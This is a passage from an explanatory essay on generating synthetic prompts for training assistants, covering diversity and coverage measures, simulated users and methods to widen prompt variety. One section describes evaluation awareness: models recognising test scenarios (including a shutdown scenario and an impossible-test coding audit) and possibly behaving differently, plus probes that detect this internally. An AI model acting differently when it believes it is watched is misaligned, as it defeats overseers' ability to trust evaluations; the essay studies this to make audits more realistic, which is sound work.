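| 40 equally common problems, ten in each kind of request | 2,500 | 0.975 | 40 |
| 100 equally common problems in repairs, rent and eviction | 0 | 0.990 | 100 |

Removing the only prompt about a threat lowers the Vendi score by about 0.1%. The set with 100 problems scores two and a half times as high as the set with 40, but contains no prompts about threats. Adding threats as a problem as common as each of the others would raise its score only from 100 to 101, the same gain as adding another type of plumbing fault.

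Variants of the score can give rare items more weight. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends it to a family of diversity numbers from ecology that differ in how much weight they give common species. At order zero, the score counts the eigenvalues above zero, so the first set in the table would score 4 and the second 3. This works only because the invented prompts fall into perfectly separate groups. With real embeddings, small differences in wording also produce eigenvalues above zero, so the count is a poor measure of how many subjects the prompts cover.

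Coverage and diversity can rank generators differently in real data as well. Friedman and Dieng compared two image generators, ADM and StyleGAN2, on pictures of cats. By a standard estimate, ADM covered 52% of the range of real images and StyleGAN2 covered 43%, but StyleGAN2 had a slightly higher Vendi score, 13.55 against 13.09.

### The BiasGRPO comparison

Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) used a Vendi score in *BiasGRPO* to support a claim about breadth. They were trying to reduce social bias in a language model through reinforcement learning. They started with 1,145 existing questions about race, gender and religion, and had three commercial models write 8,855 more. They also took 10,000 comments from Civil Comments, a collection of social media posts, and cut each after eleven tokens (words or parts of words). The models then wrote a favourable and an unfavourable completion for each new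 question and each comment.

A random sample of 10,000 synthetic texts had a Vendi score of 126.70, compared with 174.07 for the 10,000 human-written comments. Reddy and colleagues concluded that the synthetic data retained 73% of the human diversity and had "a wide breadth of distinct bias scenarios". The score gives some reason to think that the models had not simply repeated a few texts, but the stronger conclusion has several problems.

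The synthetic sample mixed prompts with completions. If every synthetic text had an equal chance of selection, only about a fifth of the sample was prompts. Many of the other texts were completions of human comments, and much of their variety in subject probably came from those comments. The score therefore doesn't isolate the variety of the questions the models wrote. Reddy and colleagues also don't name a similarity function when they describe the comparison, so readers can't tell what kind of difference the 126.70 units represent.

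The baseline is a poor match too. Truncated social media comments may be very diverse, but people asking an assistant about disability or religion don't write in that form. Even a score equal to the human baseline's would not show that the two sets overlapped.

Most importantly, Reddy and colleagues chose the questions' eleven domains in advance, including age, disability, nationality and two combinations of race with another characteristic. The questions could completely omit a prejudice outside that list, such as prejudice against an accent, with almost no effect on the score. To support a claim about breadth, the researchers would need to sample real requests in which bias matters and count how many have a close match among the questions.

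Reddy and colleagues' training set may have had a gap that the score could not detect. When they repeated the training on a version of Llama 3.2, accuracy on BBQ, a test of stereotyping in ambiguous situations, fell from 48.69% to 47.15%. They suggest that the training set had too few prompts resembling those in BBQ. It had 999, under 5% of the total. They did not test this explanation, and training on the same data had improved the BBQ score of their main model, Phi-2, so the number of prompts can't fully explain the drop.

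### Counting by category

A more direct check is to define the categories that matter and count the prompts in each. People or a judge model can assign the labels. Havrilla and colleagues note that such measures capture distinctions that general text similarity misses, although someone has to design the categories for each subject. Labels can also record the skills a prompt requires or how much the target model could learn from it, but these mainly concern difficulty.

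The total variation distance, ½ · Σ |p − q|, is one summary of the difference between each category's share p in real use and its share q in the generated set. For the tenant prompts it is 0.20, so a fifth of the generated prompts would have to change category to match real use. Threats contribute only 0.005 of this, so the ratio p/q for each category is more useful. The ratio is 0.75 for repairs, 1.6 for rent and deposits, 9 for eviction and 100 for threats.

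For a rare category, the number of prompts to generate follows from simple probability. If each of N prompts falls in the category independently with probability q, then:

expected number = N · q

probability of none = (1 − q)^N

With q at 0.01% for threats, 10,000 prompts contain one threat on average, and the second formula gives the 37% chance, mentioned earlier, that they contain none. A 95% chance of getting at least one takes about 30,000 prompts. Getting 20 on average would take 200,000 prompts, of which about 160,000 would be repair requests. If the developer instead asked for threats by name and the generator complied, 20 prompts would be enough, a reduction by a factor of 10,000. Those 20 prompts may still resemble one another.

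The same arithmetic limits what a developer can learn by inspecting a sample. A developer who labels 1,000 randomly chosen prompts and finds no threats can conclude with 95% confidence only that threats make up less than about 0.3% of the set. Category counts also share a weakness with the BiasGRPO domains, because they can't show that a category is missing if nobody has defined it.

### The two-sample classifier test

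A classifier can detect differences between generated and real prompts that nobody has listed. The developer takes equal numbers of each, labels them by source, and trains a simple classifier on part of the data to predict a prompt's source from its embedding. The developer then tests the classifier on the remaining prompts, usually by measuring AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen real prompt a higher "real" score than a randomly chosen generated one. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier can't tell the two sets apart, and 1.0 means it separates them perfectly.

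A high AUC shows that the sets differ but not how. Generated prompts might cover every subject and still be easy to recognise because they contain no spelling mistakes. In the tenant example, a classifier could reach an AUC of about 0.61 from the different mix of subjects alone, so a much higher value would point to differences in wording or detail within each subject.

The AUC can also be low when the generated prompts miss a rare category entirely. Suppose they matched real prompts perfectly except that they never mentioned threats, which appear in 1% of real prompts. The best possible classifier would recognise that 1% and could only guess on the rest, so its AUC would be 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505.

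### Training and test prompts in a safety study

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used both category counts and a classifier to compare their training prompts with their test prompts. They took three models whose built-in safety behaviour others had removed and trained them to prefer safe responses to unsafe ones. The training data came from two public collections and the test prompts from three safety benchmarks, so the study doesn't measure a generator's output, and its figures describe coverage of benchmarks rather than of real use.

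GPT-4o-mini sorted the prompts into eleven categories of harm and a group for the rest. Seven categories each made up less than 5% of the training prompts. Together they made up 14% of the training prompts but 39% of the test prompts. The table gives these totals and some of the categories. The last two columns show how often the models gave harmful responses after ordinary preference training and after Kumar and colleagues' staged method, which introduces easier examples first.

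| Category | Share of training prompts | Share of test prompts | Harmful responses, ordinary training | Harmful responses, staged training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 11.8% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 6.4% | 36.2% | 4.5% |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 24.8% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
| Other or not clearly harmful | 10.6% | 4.4% | 51.8% | 32.1% |
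| All seven categories under 5% of training | 14.0% | 38.6% | 29.7% | 7.5% |
| All remaining prompts | 86.3% | 61.3% | 16.5% | 4.4% |

The classifier separated the training prompts from each benchmark almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.964, 0.978 and 0.998. As a control, Kumar and colleagues split the training prompts into two halves and got an AUC of 0.503, with a standard deviation of 0.014. A second embedding model gave similar results. Given the control's standard deviation, the AUC of 0.505 from the tenant example would be indistinguishable from no difference.

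The mix of categories explains only a small part of this separation. The best possible classifier using only the category shares would reach an AUC of about 0.68 on the combined test prompts. Much of the rest probably comes from wording and format. Kumar and colleagues' printed examples from one benchmark are commands to write a script or outline a plan, while their examples from the training collections are questions. The high AUC therefore confirms that the test prompts were unfamiliar, but it is weak evidence that their subjects were unfamiliar.

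After ordinary training, the models gave harmful responses almost twice as often in the thinly covered categories as elsewhere. This is consistent with coverage mattering, but frequency is not the only factor. The models gave no harmful responses about child sexual abuse, which made up under 1% of training prompts, but many about illegal activity, which made up 26%.

Staged training also greatly reduced harmful responses about malware without adding any prompts on the subject. Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the improvement was largest where coverage was thinnest, at 22.2 percentage points compared with 12.1 elsewhere, but harmful responses fell by about three quarters in both groups. Safe behaviour can evidently carry over from common categories to rare ones, to an extent that depends on the training method as well as the prompts.

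## What a generator leaves out, and why

A blind spot is a kind of prompt that matters in use but that the generator almost never writes. Coverage measures can help a developer find one, but they don't show what caused it, and different causes need different remedies. For example, a higher temperature may bring back prompts that sampling had made rare, but it won't give a model examples of how frightened tenants write. Researchers have studied several likely causes, though often in the answers models give rather than the prompts models write.

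### Sampling favours typical outputs

Self-Instruct kept only the most probable words up to 50% of the total probability, a method called nucleus sampling. The cut-off is often higher, at 90%, but it can still remove rare choices. Suppose again that the tenant generator chooses the kind of request in a single step. Repairs (80%) and rent and deposits (19%) together exceed 90%, so the program would discard eviction and threats. It would also discard them if the generator had the correct proportions, because repairs and rent make up 90% of real requests. Actual generators write word by word, so a rare subject can still enter through a common word, but each improbable word it requires may be discarded.

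Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, measured the loss in three open models with public training data. They took openings of three to five tokens from that data and had each model write the next two to four. They then compared the models' continuations with the original ones. Their measure is a version of the Vendi score that takes out the variety already present in the openings:

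conditional score = exp( entropy of opening–continuation pairs − entropy of openings )

The result is roughly the effective number of different continuations, after allowing for differences between the openings. The table shows the scores for 20,000 samples. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word, and ancestral sampling draws from the model's full distribution.

| Model | Training data | Greedy | Nucleus (0.9) | Ancestral |
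|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 338.6 | 218.9 | 287.3 | 297.3 |
| Pythia | 262.6 | 176.4 | 232.2 | 241.8 |
| GPT-Neo | 260.0 | 179.4 | 229.6 | 238.5 |

Sampling settings explain much, but not all, of the loss. Even ancestral sampling scored 8% to 12% below the training data, so the models' distributions appear to be somewhat narrower than the text they learned from. The gap generally grew with the number of samples, which matters for anyone generating millions of prompts. The gap shrank when the model had more context. For 16-token continuations by GPT-Neo, the average gap was 57.2 after an 8-token opening and 12.8 after a 32-token one.

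These were base models continuing ordinary text, so the percentages don't apply to an assistant writing tenants' requests. But the effect of context suggests that a generator given a detailed situation will lose less variety than one asked only for "a message from a tenant".

### Post-training narrows the default

Post-training can narrow outputs much further. Researchers call the extreme case mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few typical forms. The reinforcement-learning objective from the first section shows how this can happen. For a single prompt x, the distribution of outputs y that maximises it is:

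π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Here π₀ is the model before training, r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty on drift. If the reward for one style of output is higher by Δ, training multiplies the odds of that style by exp(Δ/β). Suppose a model writes tidy and untidy text equally often, and the reward for tidy text is higher by 0.1. With β at 0.02, the odds of tidy text become e⁵, or about 148 to 1, and untidy text falls from 50% of outputs to 0.7%. A slight preference among raters can therefore lead the model to write almost entirely in one style.

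Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether such training changes only what a model does by default or also what it can do on request. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that express opposite sides of one of six pairs of cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of three models (GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4), they fine-tuned one copy towards each side of each pair. They then asked new questions, both neutrally and with an instruction to answer from a stated side.

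With neutral wording, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions well before they had seen the whole training set once. With more training, they became worse at taking the opposite side when told to. Preference-based training had similar effects in the models the researchers tried it on. In most failures, the models could no longer identify which answer expressed the opposite view, and only a small share looked like refusal to follow the instruction. A little fine-tuning on identifying the answers raised Llama-3.1's success rate at following these instructions from near zero to over 90%, while its default choice stayed largely the same.

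This matters for prompt generation because developers usually try to fix a narrow default by asking for something else. If the tenant requests are all calm and polite, developers can ask for angry ones, but this works only if the generator can still write them. The problem may be less severe in commercial models, which learn from many objectives at once, than in the experiment, where the training was deliberately one-sided. The models also kept their ability to argue the opposite side for longer when they wrote free text instead of choosing an option, although it eventually declined there too. Prompts are free text, so prompt writing may be affected less than the multiple-choice results suggest.

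### Simulated users and real ones

A generator is also limited by what its training data describe. Generated news articles, for instance, favour some regions of the world, as the next section explains. A generator of tenants' questions might cover national housing law well but handle the procedures of one city's emergency housing office badly.

Even on a familiar subject, models write differently from people. Post-training teaches an assistant to write complete, well-organised, grammatical text, while people asking for help often leave out important facts and supply them later. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) compared real users' messages with those of models playing the user. They also trained a model, UserLM-8b, on 343,951 WildChat conversations to write the user's turns.

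The researchers took 2,000 opening messages from each source and compared the words used in pairs of messages, with a higher score meaning fewer words in common. Real users scored 94.0%, UserLM-8b 94.6% and GPT-4o 74.4%. GPT-4o's messages were more alike even though it had instructions to be brief, reveal information gradually and make occasional typing errors.

The difference can change how good an assistant appears. In simulated coding and mathematics conversations, GPT-4o's performance as the assistant fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when UserLM-8b played the user instead of a prompted assistant model. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. That is plausible, but a small simulator may also garble some tasks in ways that people would not. Only a trial with people on the same tasks could separate the two explanations.

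Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, studied 24 simulators, including much newer models. They took 5,000 real WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. A model summarised each user's goal, and every simulator then conducted its own conversation with the same goals. Another model described how each user behaved, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to answers. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters and compared the share of real users in each cluster, P, with the share of simulated ones, Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

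JS(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P ‖ M) + ½ · KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ · (P + Q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result is zero when the two distributions match, and rises when simulators miss real behaviour or add behaviour that real users rarely show.

| Source of the user's messages | Divergence on coding | Divergence on writing |
|---|---|---|
| A second group of real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
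| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |

Since the goals came from real conversations, the choice of subject can't explain these gaps. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced some difficult behaviour well, such as rejecting a proposed solution or pointing out an error. It missed terse messages, purely transactional exchanges and blunt orders, and it added thanks, enthusiasm, greetings and farewells that real users seldom included.

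Some of the measured gap may arise because the real users were talking to ChatGPT and the simulated ones to a Qwen3.5 model, and people may well behave differently with a different assistant. UserLM-8b also has an advantage, because its training data overlap with the test conversations.

Naous and colleagues found that better assistants make worse user simulators, but in Mehri and colleagues' results the strongest commercial models were among the closest to real users. Evidence on post-training is also mixed. In a preliminary test by Mehri and colleagues, the base version of a small Qwen model matched real users' writing more closely than the post-trained version did. Naous and colleagues also got better user models by starting from base models. But before any training as a user model, the post-trained version of Llama 3 8B predicted real users' messages better than the base version did.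 Post-training may make a model better at predicting conversations while making its own writing more like an assistant's.

Real users are not always more varied than synthetic ones. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) used a model to extract facts and preferences about each user from real and synthetic conversations, then measured the average embedding distance between users. The average was 0.656 for uniformly sampled WildChat users, within the range of three synthetic datasets (0.649 to 0.706). Many of the real users talked only about coding or had barely used the chatbot. After filtering, the researchers selected 5,000 real users with an average distance of 0.737.

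That last figure favours real data less than it seems to, because the real data were selected by a procedure that favoured diversity and the synthetic sets were not. Su and colleagues also advised against using average distance as a measure. Still, the result usefully corrects the idea that human data are automatically diverse, though it is no evidence that the synthetic users cover real use.

Zhang and colleagues found a clearer difference in how much the conversations revealed. Human annotators judged a further 22% of the extracted attributes problematic when they came from real conversations. The most common error was overgeneralisation, such as concluding that someone was learning French because they had once asked for a translation. The annotators agreed only moderately, so the exact figure is uncertain. But an assistant trained on synthetic conversations could easily expect users to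 describe themselves more clearly than they do.

### Different models have similar habits

If every model had different gaps, a developer could fill them by using several generators. Suppose each of two generators misses 10% of the situations that matter. If their gaps are independent, the two together miss only 1%, but if their gaps are identical, they still miss 10%.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, argue that models are closer to the second case. They took 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 responses to each from each of 25 models. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average embedding similarity between one model's responses exceeded 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models even produced the same motto for a social media page, word for word. The researchers suggest shared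 data sources, or training on other models' output, as possible causes, but companies disclose too little for anyone to check. (A later section discusses how repeated training on generated data can narrow it further.)

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that these similarities need a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of randomly paired responses, mostly 0.1 to 0.2, and note in their current text that this is not a matched baseline. Two answers to the same request share a subject and a format, so they will be fairly similar whatever ideas they contain. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers that gave different ideas for the same request. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas. In Jiang and colleagues'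 data, 61.2% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some excess similarity remains, but much less than the comparison with random pairs implied.

The argument also concerns one example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters of responses, which compared time to a river or a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models and had a model label the comparison in each of 750 responses. A river appeared in 80.5%, a weaver in 13.6%, and many other images in a few responses each. Responses about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so this example exaggerates the general pattern. Nobody has measured how often people would choose a river, which is a very old metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses but suspected that a language model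 had written most of them.

In both accounts, one idea dominates across companies, which is a practical problem for someone generating prompts. The critique adds that other ideas do appear, but rarely, so different instructions may bring them out. Rewording the request to discourage obvious answers cut the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labelling model could classify, but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

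Mehri and colleagues' simulators provide more direct evidence about prompts. Of 552 comparisons between pairs of simulators, 30% had a divergence below 0.10, far smaller than any simulator's divergence from real users. Models from the same family were usually the most alike. Mixing two simulators that behaved differently brought the results slightly closer to real users. Choosing randomly between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 reduced the divergence on coding from 0.246 to 0.226. Adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to Gemma 4 31B, which behaves similarly, raised it from 0.297 to 0.346. Even the best mixture was about eight times as far from real users as a second group of real users was.

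### Realism as a separate gap

A prompt set can include every subject and every type of user and still look artificial. This matters most for scenarios that test or train a model's conduct, because a model may behave differently if it recognises that the situation isn't real. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. A later section covers how training on artificial-looking prompts affects a model.

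*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured the realism of audits by Petri, a tool in which one model invents a situation, plays the user and observes how another model behaves. The audited model had to fix a bug without changing the tests, one of which was impossible to pass. A judge then compared an audit transcript with a real one and chose the more realistic. Across 50 audits, the judge chose the audit transcript 4.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it could not tell the two apart.

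The rate rose to 32.8% when the auditor could use real system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to an assistant), real tool definitions and real codebases. In one scenario examined more closely, the judge had often cited "too clean" as a reason for identifying a transcript as an audit, and it did so much less often once the auditor had real materials. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor, the audited model and the judge, and all 25 real transcripts came from the first author's own work. The size of the improvement is therefore specific to a narrow setting, though results also improved with other judges and auditors.

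The same approach failed for ordinary user messages. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor many real messages from people in unusual or vulnerable situations as inspiration, but the messages it generated became hardly any more realistic. A likely reason is that the auditor could copy a real codebase into a scenario but still had to write the user's message in its own style. For the tenant assistant, this suggests that including a few real messages in the instructions may not be enough to make the generated ones convincing.

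Sometimes the situation itself looks like a test. In a scenario about a model facing shutdown, the audits' success rate was near zero even with real materials. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real materials to the new version raised it only to 19.3%. When the researchers compared real transcripts with one another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the harmful ones least realistic, a bias that was weaker in Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who filtered for realism with such a judge could remove genuine messages about violence or abuse because they are unusual.

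Researchers have also looked for this distinction inside models. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, a 2025 study of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, used linear probes, which look for a single direction in a model's internal activity that separates two kinds of input. The fuller version, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), describes the calculation:

v = average activation in test contexts − average activation in deployment contexts

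score(x) = v · a(x)

Here a(x) is the model's activation on prompt x, a long list of numbers from one layer, and v is rescaled to length 1. A high score means the prompt resembles the tests. The researchers built probes from six datasets at each of 80 layers, 480 in all, and kept the best probe from each dataset. They also compared the probes with random directions and with simple rules based on features such as prompt length.

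The probes distinguished real tests from real deployment prompts, and they classified existing deception tests as test-like. The researchers suggest that those prompts may already seem artificial to the model. Kissane and colleagues' results suggest that the subject of deception alone could also make a prompt resemble a test, however natural its wording.

Later work found a similar signal in many models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports probes that separated the two contexts in 35 open models, but adding the same direction to the internal activity of three models at a single layer barely changed their behaviour. This suggests that a model can carry information about whether a prompt looks like a test without that information much affecting its response. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes worked at middle to late layers in five of six models,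 but in the sixth they were near chance everywhere except the first few layers.

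## Ways to widen the range of generated prompts

A generator can usually write more kinds of prompt than it produces by default, so most remedies for narrow output change the instruction it receives. A developer can name features that a prompt must have, describe an imagined author, choose the subject at random, or supply a real document to work from. A developer can also use several generators. The range of prompts each method can produce depends on whether its extra variety comes from the developer, the generator itself or text that people have written.

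### Naming attributes

Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, had ChatGPT write texts for training small classifiers, such as one that sorts New York Times articles into 26 topics. They compared a simple instruction that named only the topic with their method, AttrPrompt, which also named a subtopic, a length, a writing style and a continent.

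The researchers asked ChatGPT which attributes mattered for the task and kept the best suggestions. They chose the possible values of each attribute in the same way. ChatGPT then checked whether each subtopic could equally belong to another topic, and the program dropped those that could. For each article, the program picked one value of every attribute at random and inserted them into the instruction. With six continents, five styles, two lengths and ten subtopics, each news topic had 600 possible instructions.

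The table shows how accurately classifiers sorted real texts after training on equal numbers of examples.

| Task | Simple instruction | AttrPrompt | Real training texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 75.5% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| Product reviews | 57.3% | 66.1% | 82.2% |
| Reddit posts | 53.5% | 63.3% | 84.2% |
| Technical questions | 42.9% | 49.0% | 67.6% |

Each AttrPrompt example cost 13% to 38% more than a simple one because the instructions were longer. But with 5% of the querying budget, classifiers trained on AttrPrompt examples matched or beat those trained on the full set of simple examples on all four tasks. Variety itself seems to have caused much of the gain. Classifiers did worse when every text used the best single value of each attribute than when the values were combined at random.

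The simple instruction also produced a strong regional bias. A classifier trained on AttrPrompt's articles classified 68.01% of the simple news articles as concerning North America and 0.69% as concerning Africa. Real New York Times articles also lean heavily towards North America, so AttrPrompt's nearly even mix was more diverse but less realistic. A developer who wanted to match real use would have to sample continents in their real proportions. The simple instruction's bias didn't always match the newspaper's, however. Far more of the real tennis articles concerned North America than Oceania, while the reverse was true of the generated ones.

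Specifying attributes adds variety only in those attributes. AttrPrompt raised the vocabulary of the generated news set from 20,600 words to 21,400, compared with 70,800 in the real articles. Average similarity between articles on the same topic fell from 0.57 to 0.47, but across the whole set it rose from 0.135 to 0.182, probably because the same continents and styles now appeared under every topic. These results come from generating labelled texts to train classifiers, which is a different task from training an assistant on prompts.

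Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to an assistant's prompts in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*. Their method, Self-Align, adds topic-guided generation to Self-Instruct. The researchers listed 20 types of question that a model with fixed training data can't answer or may get wrong, such as questions about future events or ones that require legal expertise. The base model, LLaMA-65b, proposed topics for these types. After the program removed duplicate topics, the model wrote new instructions to fit each type and topic.

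Having a person write the categories takes very little human work, and it can lead to kinds of prompt that the generator would rarely have produced otherwise. Someone at the housing organisation could write "requests from a tenant who is in danger now" and leave the generator to fill in the dangers. The prompts would then miss any danger that the generator doesn't produce.

### Personas

A persona is a short description of an imagined person, and the generator writes a prompt that this person might send. The PersonaHub collection contains 1 billion personas curated from web data, and *Polypersona* (2025) uses it as a source. *MatrAIx* (2026) presents 8.3 billion persona records, all in one format with 1,290 dimensions.

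A persona mostly changes the subject and circumstances of a prompt. For example, a tenant written as a night-shift nurse might ask whether the plumber can come after four in the afternoon. But the persona contains no examples of how a tired nurse types, so the message will probably keep the generator's usual grammar, order and completeness.

In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) compared the diversity of two sets of persona-based instructions with that of two human-written sets. One measure was the compression ratio, which is the size of a text divided by its compressed size, so more repetitive text has a higher ratio. The ratios were 2.47 and 2.58 for the human-written sets, 2.84 for PersonaHub's instructions, and 3.20 for the persona-based instructions from Tülu 3. The human-written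 sets also scored as more diverse on the other four measures. The comparison did not include model-written instructions without personas, so it does not show whether personas narrow the gap between generated and human prompts.

The researchers also tested how much detail a persona needs. They had models answer each of 100 creative-writing prompts as 100 different people. In one condition the persona was detailed, such as a public relations manager who knows about press releases for influencers, and in another it was only the opening phrase, "a PR manager". The short personas worked about as well. DeepSeek-V3's answers had a compression ratio of 2.36 without personas, 2.30 with short ones and 2.27 with detailed ones. For Llama-3.3-70B, a word limit reduced the ratio more (from 2.77 to 2.57) than either kind of persona did (to 2.71).

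Answers to the same prompt from a detailed persona and a short one had an average embedding similarity of 0.79. The similarity tended to be higher for longer prompts, with a moderate correlation of 0.36. Kambhatla and colleagues conclude that detailed instructions override the persona. This is plausible, though long prompts may differ from short ones in other ways. If so, adding a persona to a long specification of the tenant's problem would probably have little effect.

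The set of personas can have gaps too. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) draws age, occupation, income and other basic attributes from census data. This keeps those attributes in realistic proportions, but a model then supplies everything the census doesn't record. *Synthia* (2025) builds personas from real social media posts, which limits them to people who post. According to *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025), generating reliable personas for a chosen population is still an open problem, partly because existing datasets are too fragmented to reconstruct whole people.

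Models also don't always act as their personas require. *MatrAIx* reports that in a controlled study of 400 trials, agents showed or correctly suppressed the assigned behaviour 91.5% of the time. That figure measures how often agents followed their descriptions, which a model can do without resembling any real user.

### Random choice

Even a detailed instruction leaves the generator with choices, and models are poor at choosing randomly. In *GenQA*, Chen, Qadri and colleagues (2024) asked Gemini 1.0 Pro for a random colour 1,000 times and got only 33 different answers. They got 383 when they had the model list 100 colours and print the one at a given position, with a new random position each time. When the model also listed 100 variants of the chosen colour and printed one of those, they got 782.

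The method works because a list includes options that the model would almost never give as its only answer. If the program picks one of L entries at random, then:

share of prompts of kind k = (average number of entries of kind k in the list) / L

Suppose the tenant generator lists 100 problems that tenants have, and two involve threats to safety. About 2% of the prompts will then concern threats, which is 200 times the generator's usual 0.01%. If the list contains no threats, none of the prompts will concern them.

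Chen and colleagues had Gemini prepare a list of topics in advance for writing academic questions. For each question, the program picked a topic from the list, and the model listed 40 subtopics and took the one at a random position. The model then had to write a question that required expertise in the subtopic but was not about the subtopic itself. Without that requirement, a request for a question on cultural anthropology tended to produce questions about the discipline, such as who founded it.

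The researchers compared several designs on 3,000 questions each, measuring how similar each question was to its nearest neighbour. The designs that produced the most diverse questions gave the random list position in the instruction, but the model then gets the number before it writes the list and may arrange the list accordingly. Telling the model to choose evenly from its own list avoided this problem but produced less diverse questions.

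The main drawback is that the developer throws away text, up to 200 list entries for a single colour. The benefits in training were modest. Llama-3-8B won 9.3% of comparisons with GPT-4 after training on part of GenQA, compared with 6.5% after training on an equal amount of UltraChat, an earlier synthetic set. Training on all 11 million GenQA questions gave 9.2%, but against a weaker opponent the model won 23.6% of comparisons after training on the full set and 20.4% after training on the part.

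Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, get the randomness from the model itself. In one of their tests, GPT-4o had to answer "heads" 30% of the time and "tails" 70%. Its average distance from this target was exactly what a model would score by answering "tails" every time. Their remedy is to have the model write a random string and calculate its choice from the characters. A common calculation adds up the characters' numerical codes, c, and takes the remainder after division by the number of options, M:

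choice = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) mod M

The string k7Qx has the character codes 107, 55, 81 and 120, which add up to 363. With five options numbered from 0 to 4, the model divides 363 by 5, gets a remainder of 3 and takes option 3.

The characters don't have to be perfectly random. Let dᵢ be the total variation distance between the i-th character's remainder and an even spread over the options. If the characters are independent and M is a prime number, the distance of the final choice from an even spread is at most:

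(√(M − 1) / 2) · (2d₁) · (2d₂) · … · (2dₙ)

With five options and a distance of 0.25 for every character, this limit is about 0.06 for a string of four characters and 0.001 for ten. A finite number of samples adds further error. A model's characters are not independent, but Misaki and Akiba prove a related result that allows for some dependence.

The method also helped on open-ended requests. On the NoveltyBench benchmark, which counts how many of eight answers are distinct, DeepSeek-R1's average rose from 4.70 to 6.19, compared with 5.57 when the temperature was raised to 1.0. These were answers to users' requests, so the gain for training prompts could differ. The calculations also require the model to write extra text, and models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters may get them wrong. If the developer already has a list of options, an ordinary random number generator can choose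 from it with less computation.

None of these methods can overcome the generator's blind spots when the generator writes the options itself. ChatGPT proposed AttrPrompt's attributes, LLaMA proposed Self-Align's topics, Gemini wrote GenQA's topic list, and DeepSeek-R1 usually used its random string to choose from a list of its own ideas. Random selection spreads the prompts over the list but can't select an option that is missing from it. For example, if the generator's list of dangers to tenants includes gas leaks and violent neighbours but omits landlords who let themselves in at night, drawing from the list will never select that danger.

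A written list is still easier to correct than a large prompt set. A housing adviser can read 100 entries in a few minutes and add what is missing, whereas nobody is likely to read 10,000 prompts. The adviser has to add entries as well as judge them. In AttrPrompt, people selected from ChatGPT's suggestions, which could remove poor ones but not add any that ChatGPT had missed.

### Grounding

Real text can supply subjects that neither the developer nor the generator would think of. Grounding means generating each prompt from a real document, conversation or record. (The next section covers documents as a source of problems in self-play.)

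Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, treated passages from web pages as answers and had a model write instructions for them. They first fine-tuned LLaMA on 3,200 human-written pairs to predict an instruction from its answer, then used it to write instructions for 502,133 passages. Another copy of LLaMA, fine-tuned on the same human-written pairs to predict answers from instructions, rated each new pair on a five-point scale. They trained on the best pairs and used the improved model to rate all the new pairs again. Only 41,821 pairs, about 8%, passed the strictest cut-off in this second round.

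The rating step was essential because training on unrated pairs did not improve the model, however many the researchers used. Adding highly rated pairs steadily improved it. The final 65-billion-parameter model won 83.7% of comparisons with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Guanaco, a model of the same size trained on 9,000 human-annotated examples, won 71.8%.

This method draws answers from across the web, but it can produce only instructions that some published passage would answer. A leaflet on eviction might lead to the question "How much notice must my landlord give me?" A tenant who doesn't realise that her letter is an eviction notice would ask something else, which no leaflet is written to answer.

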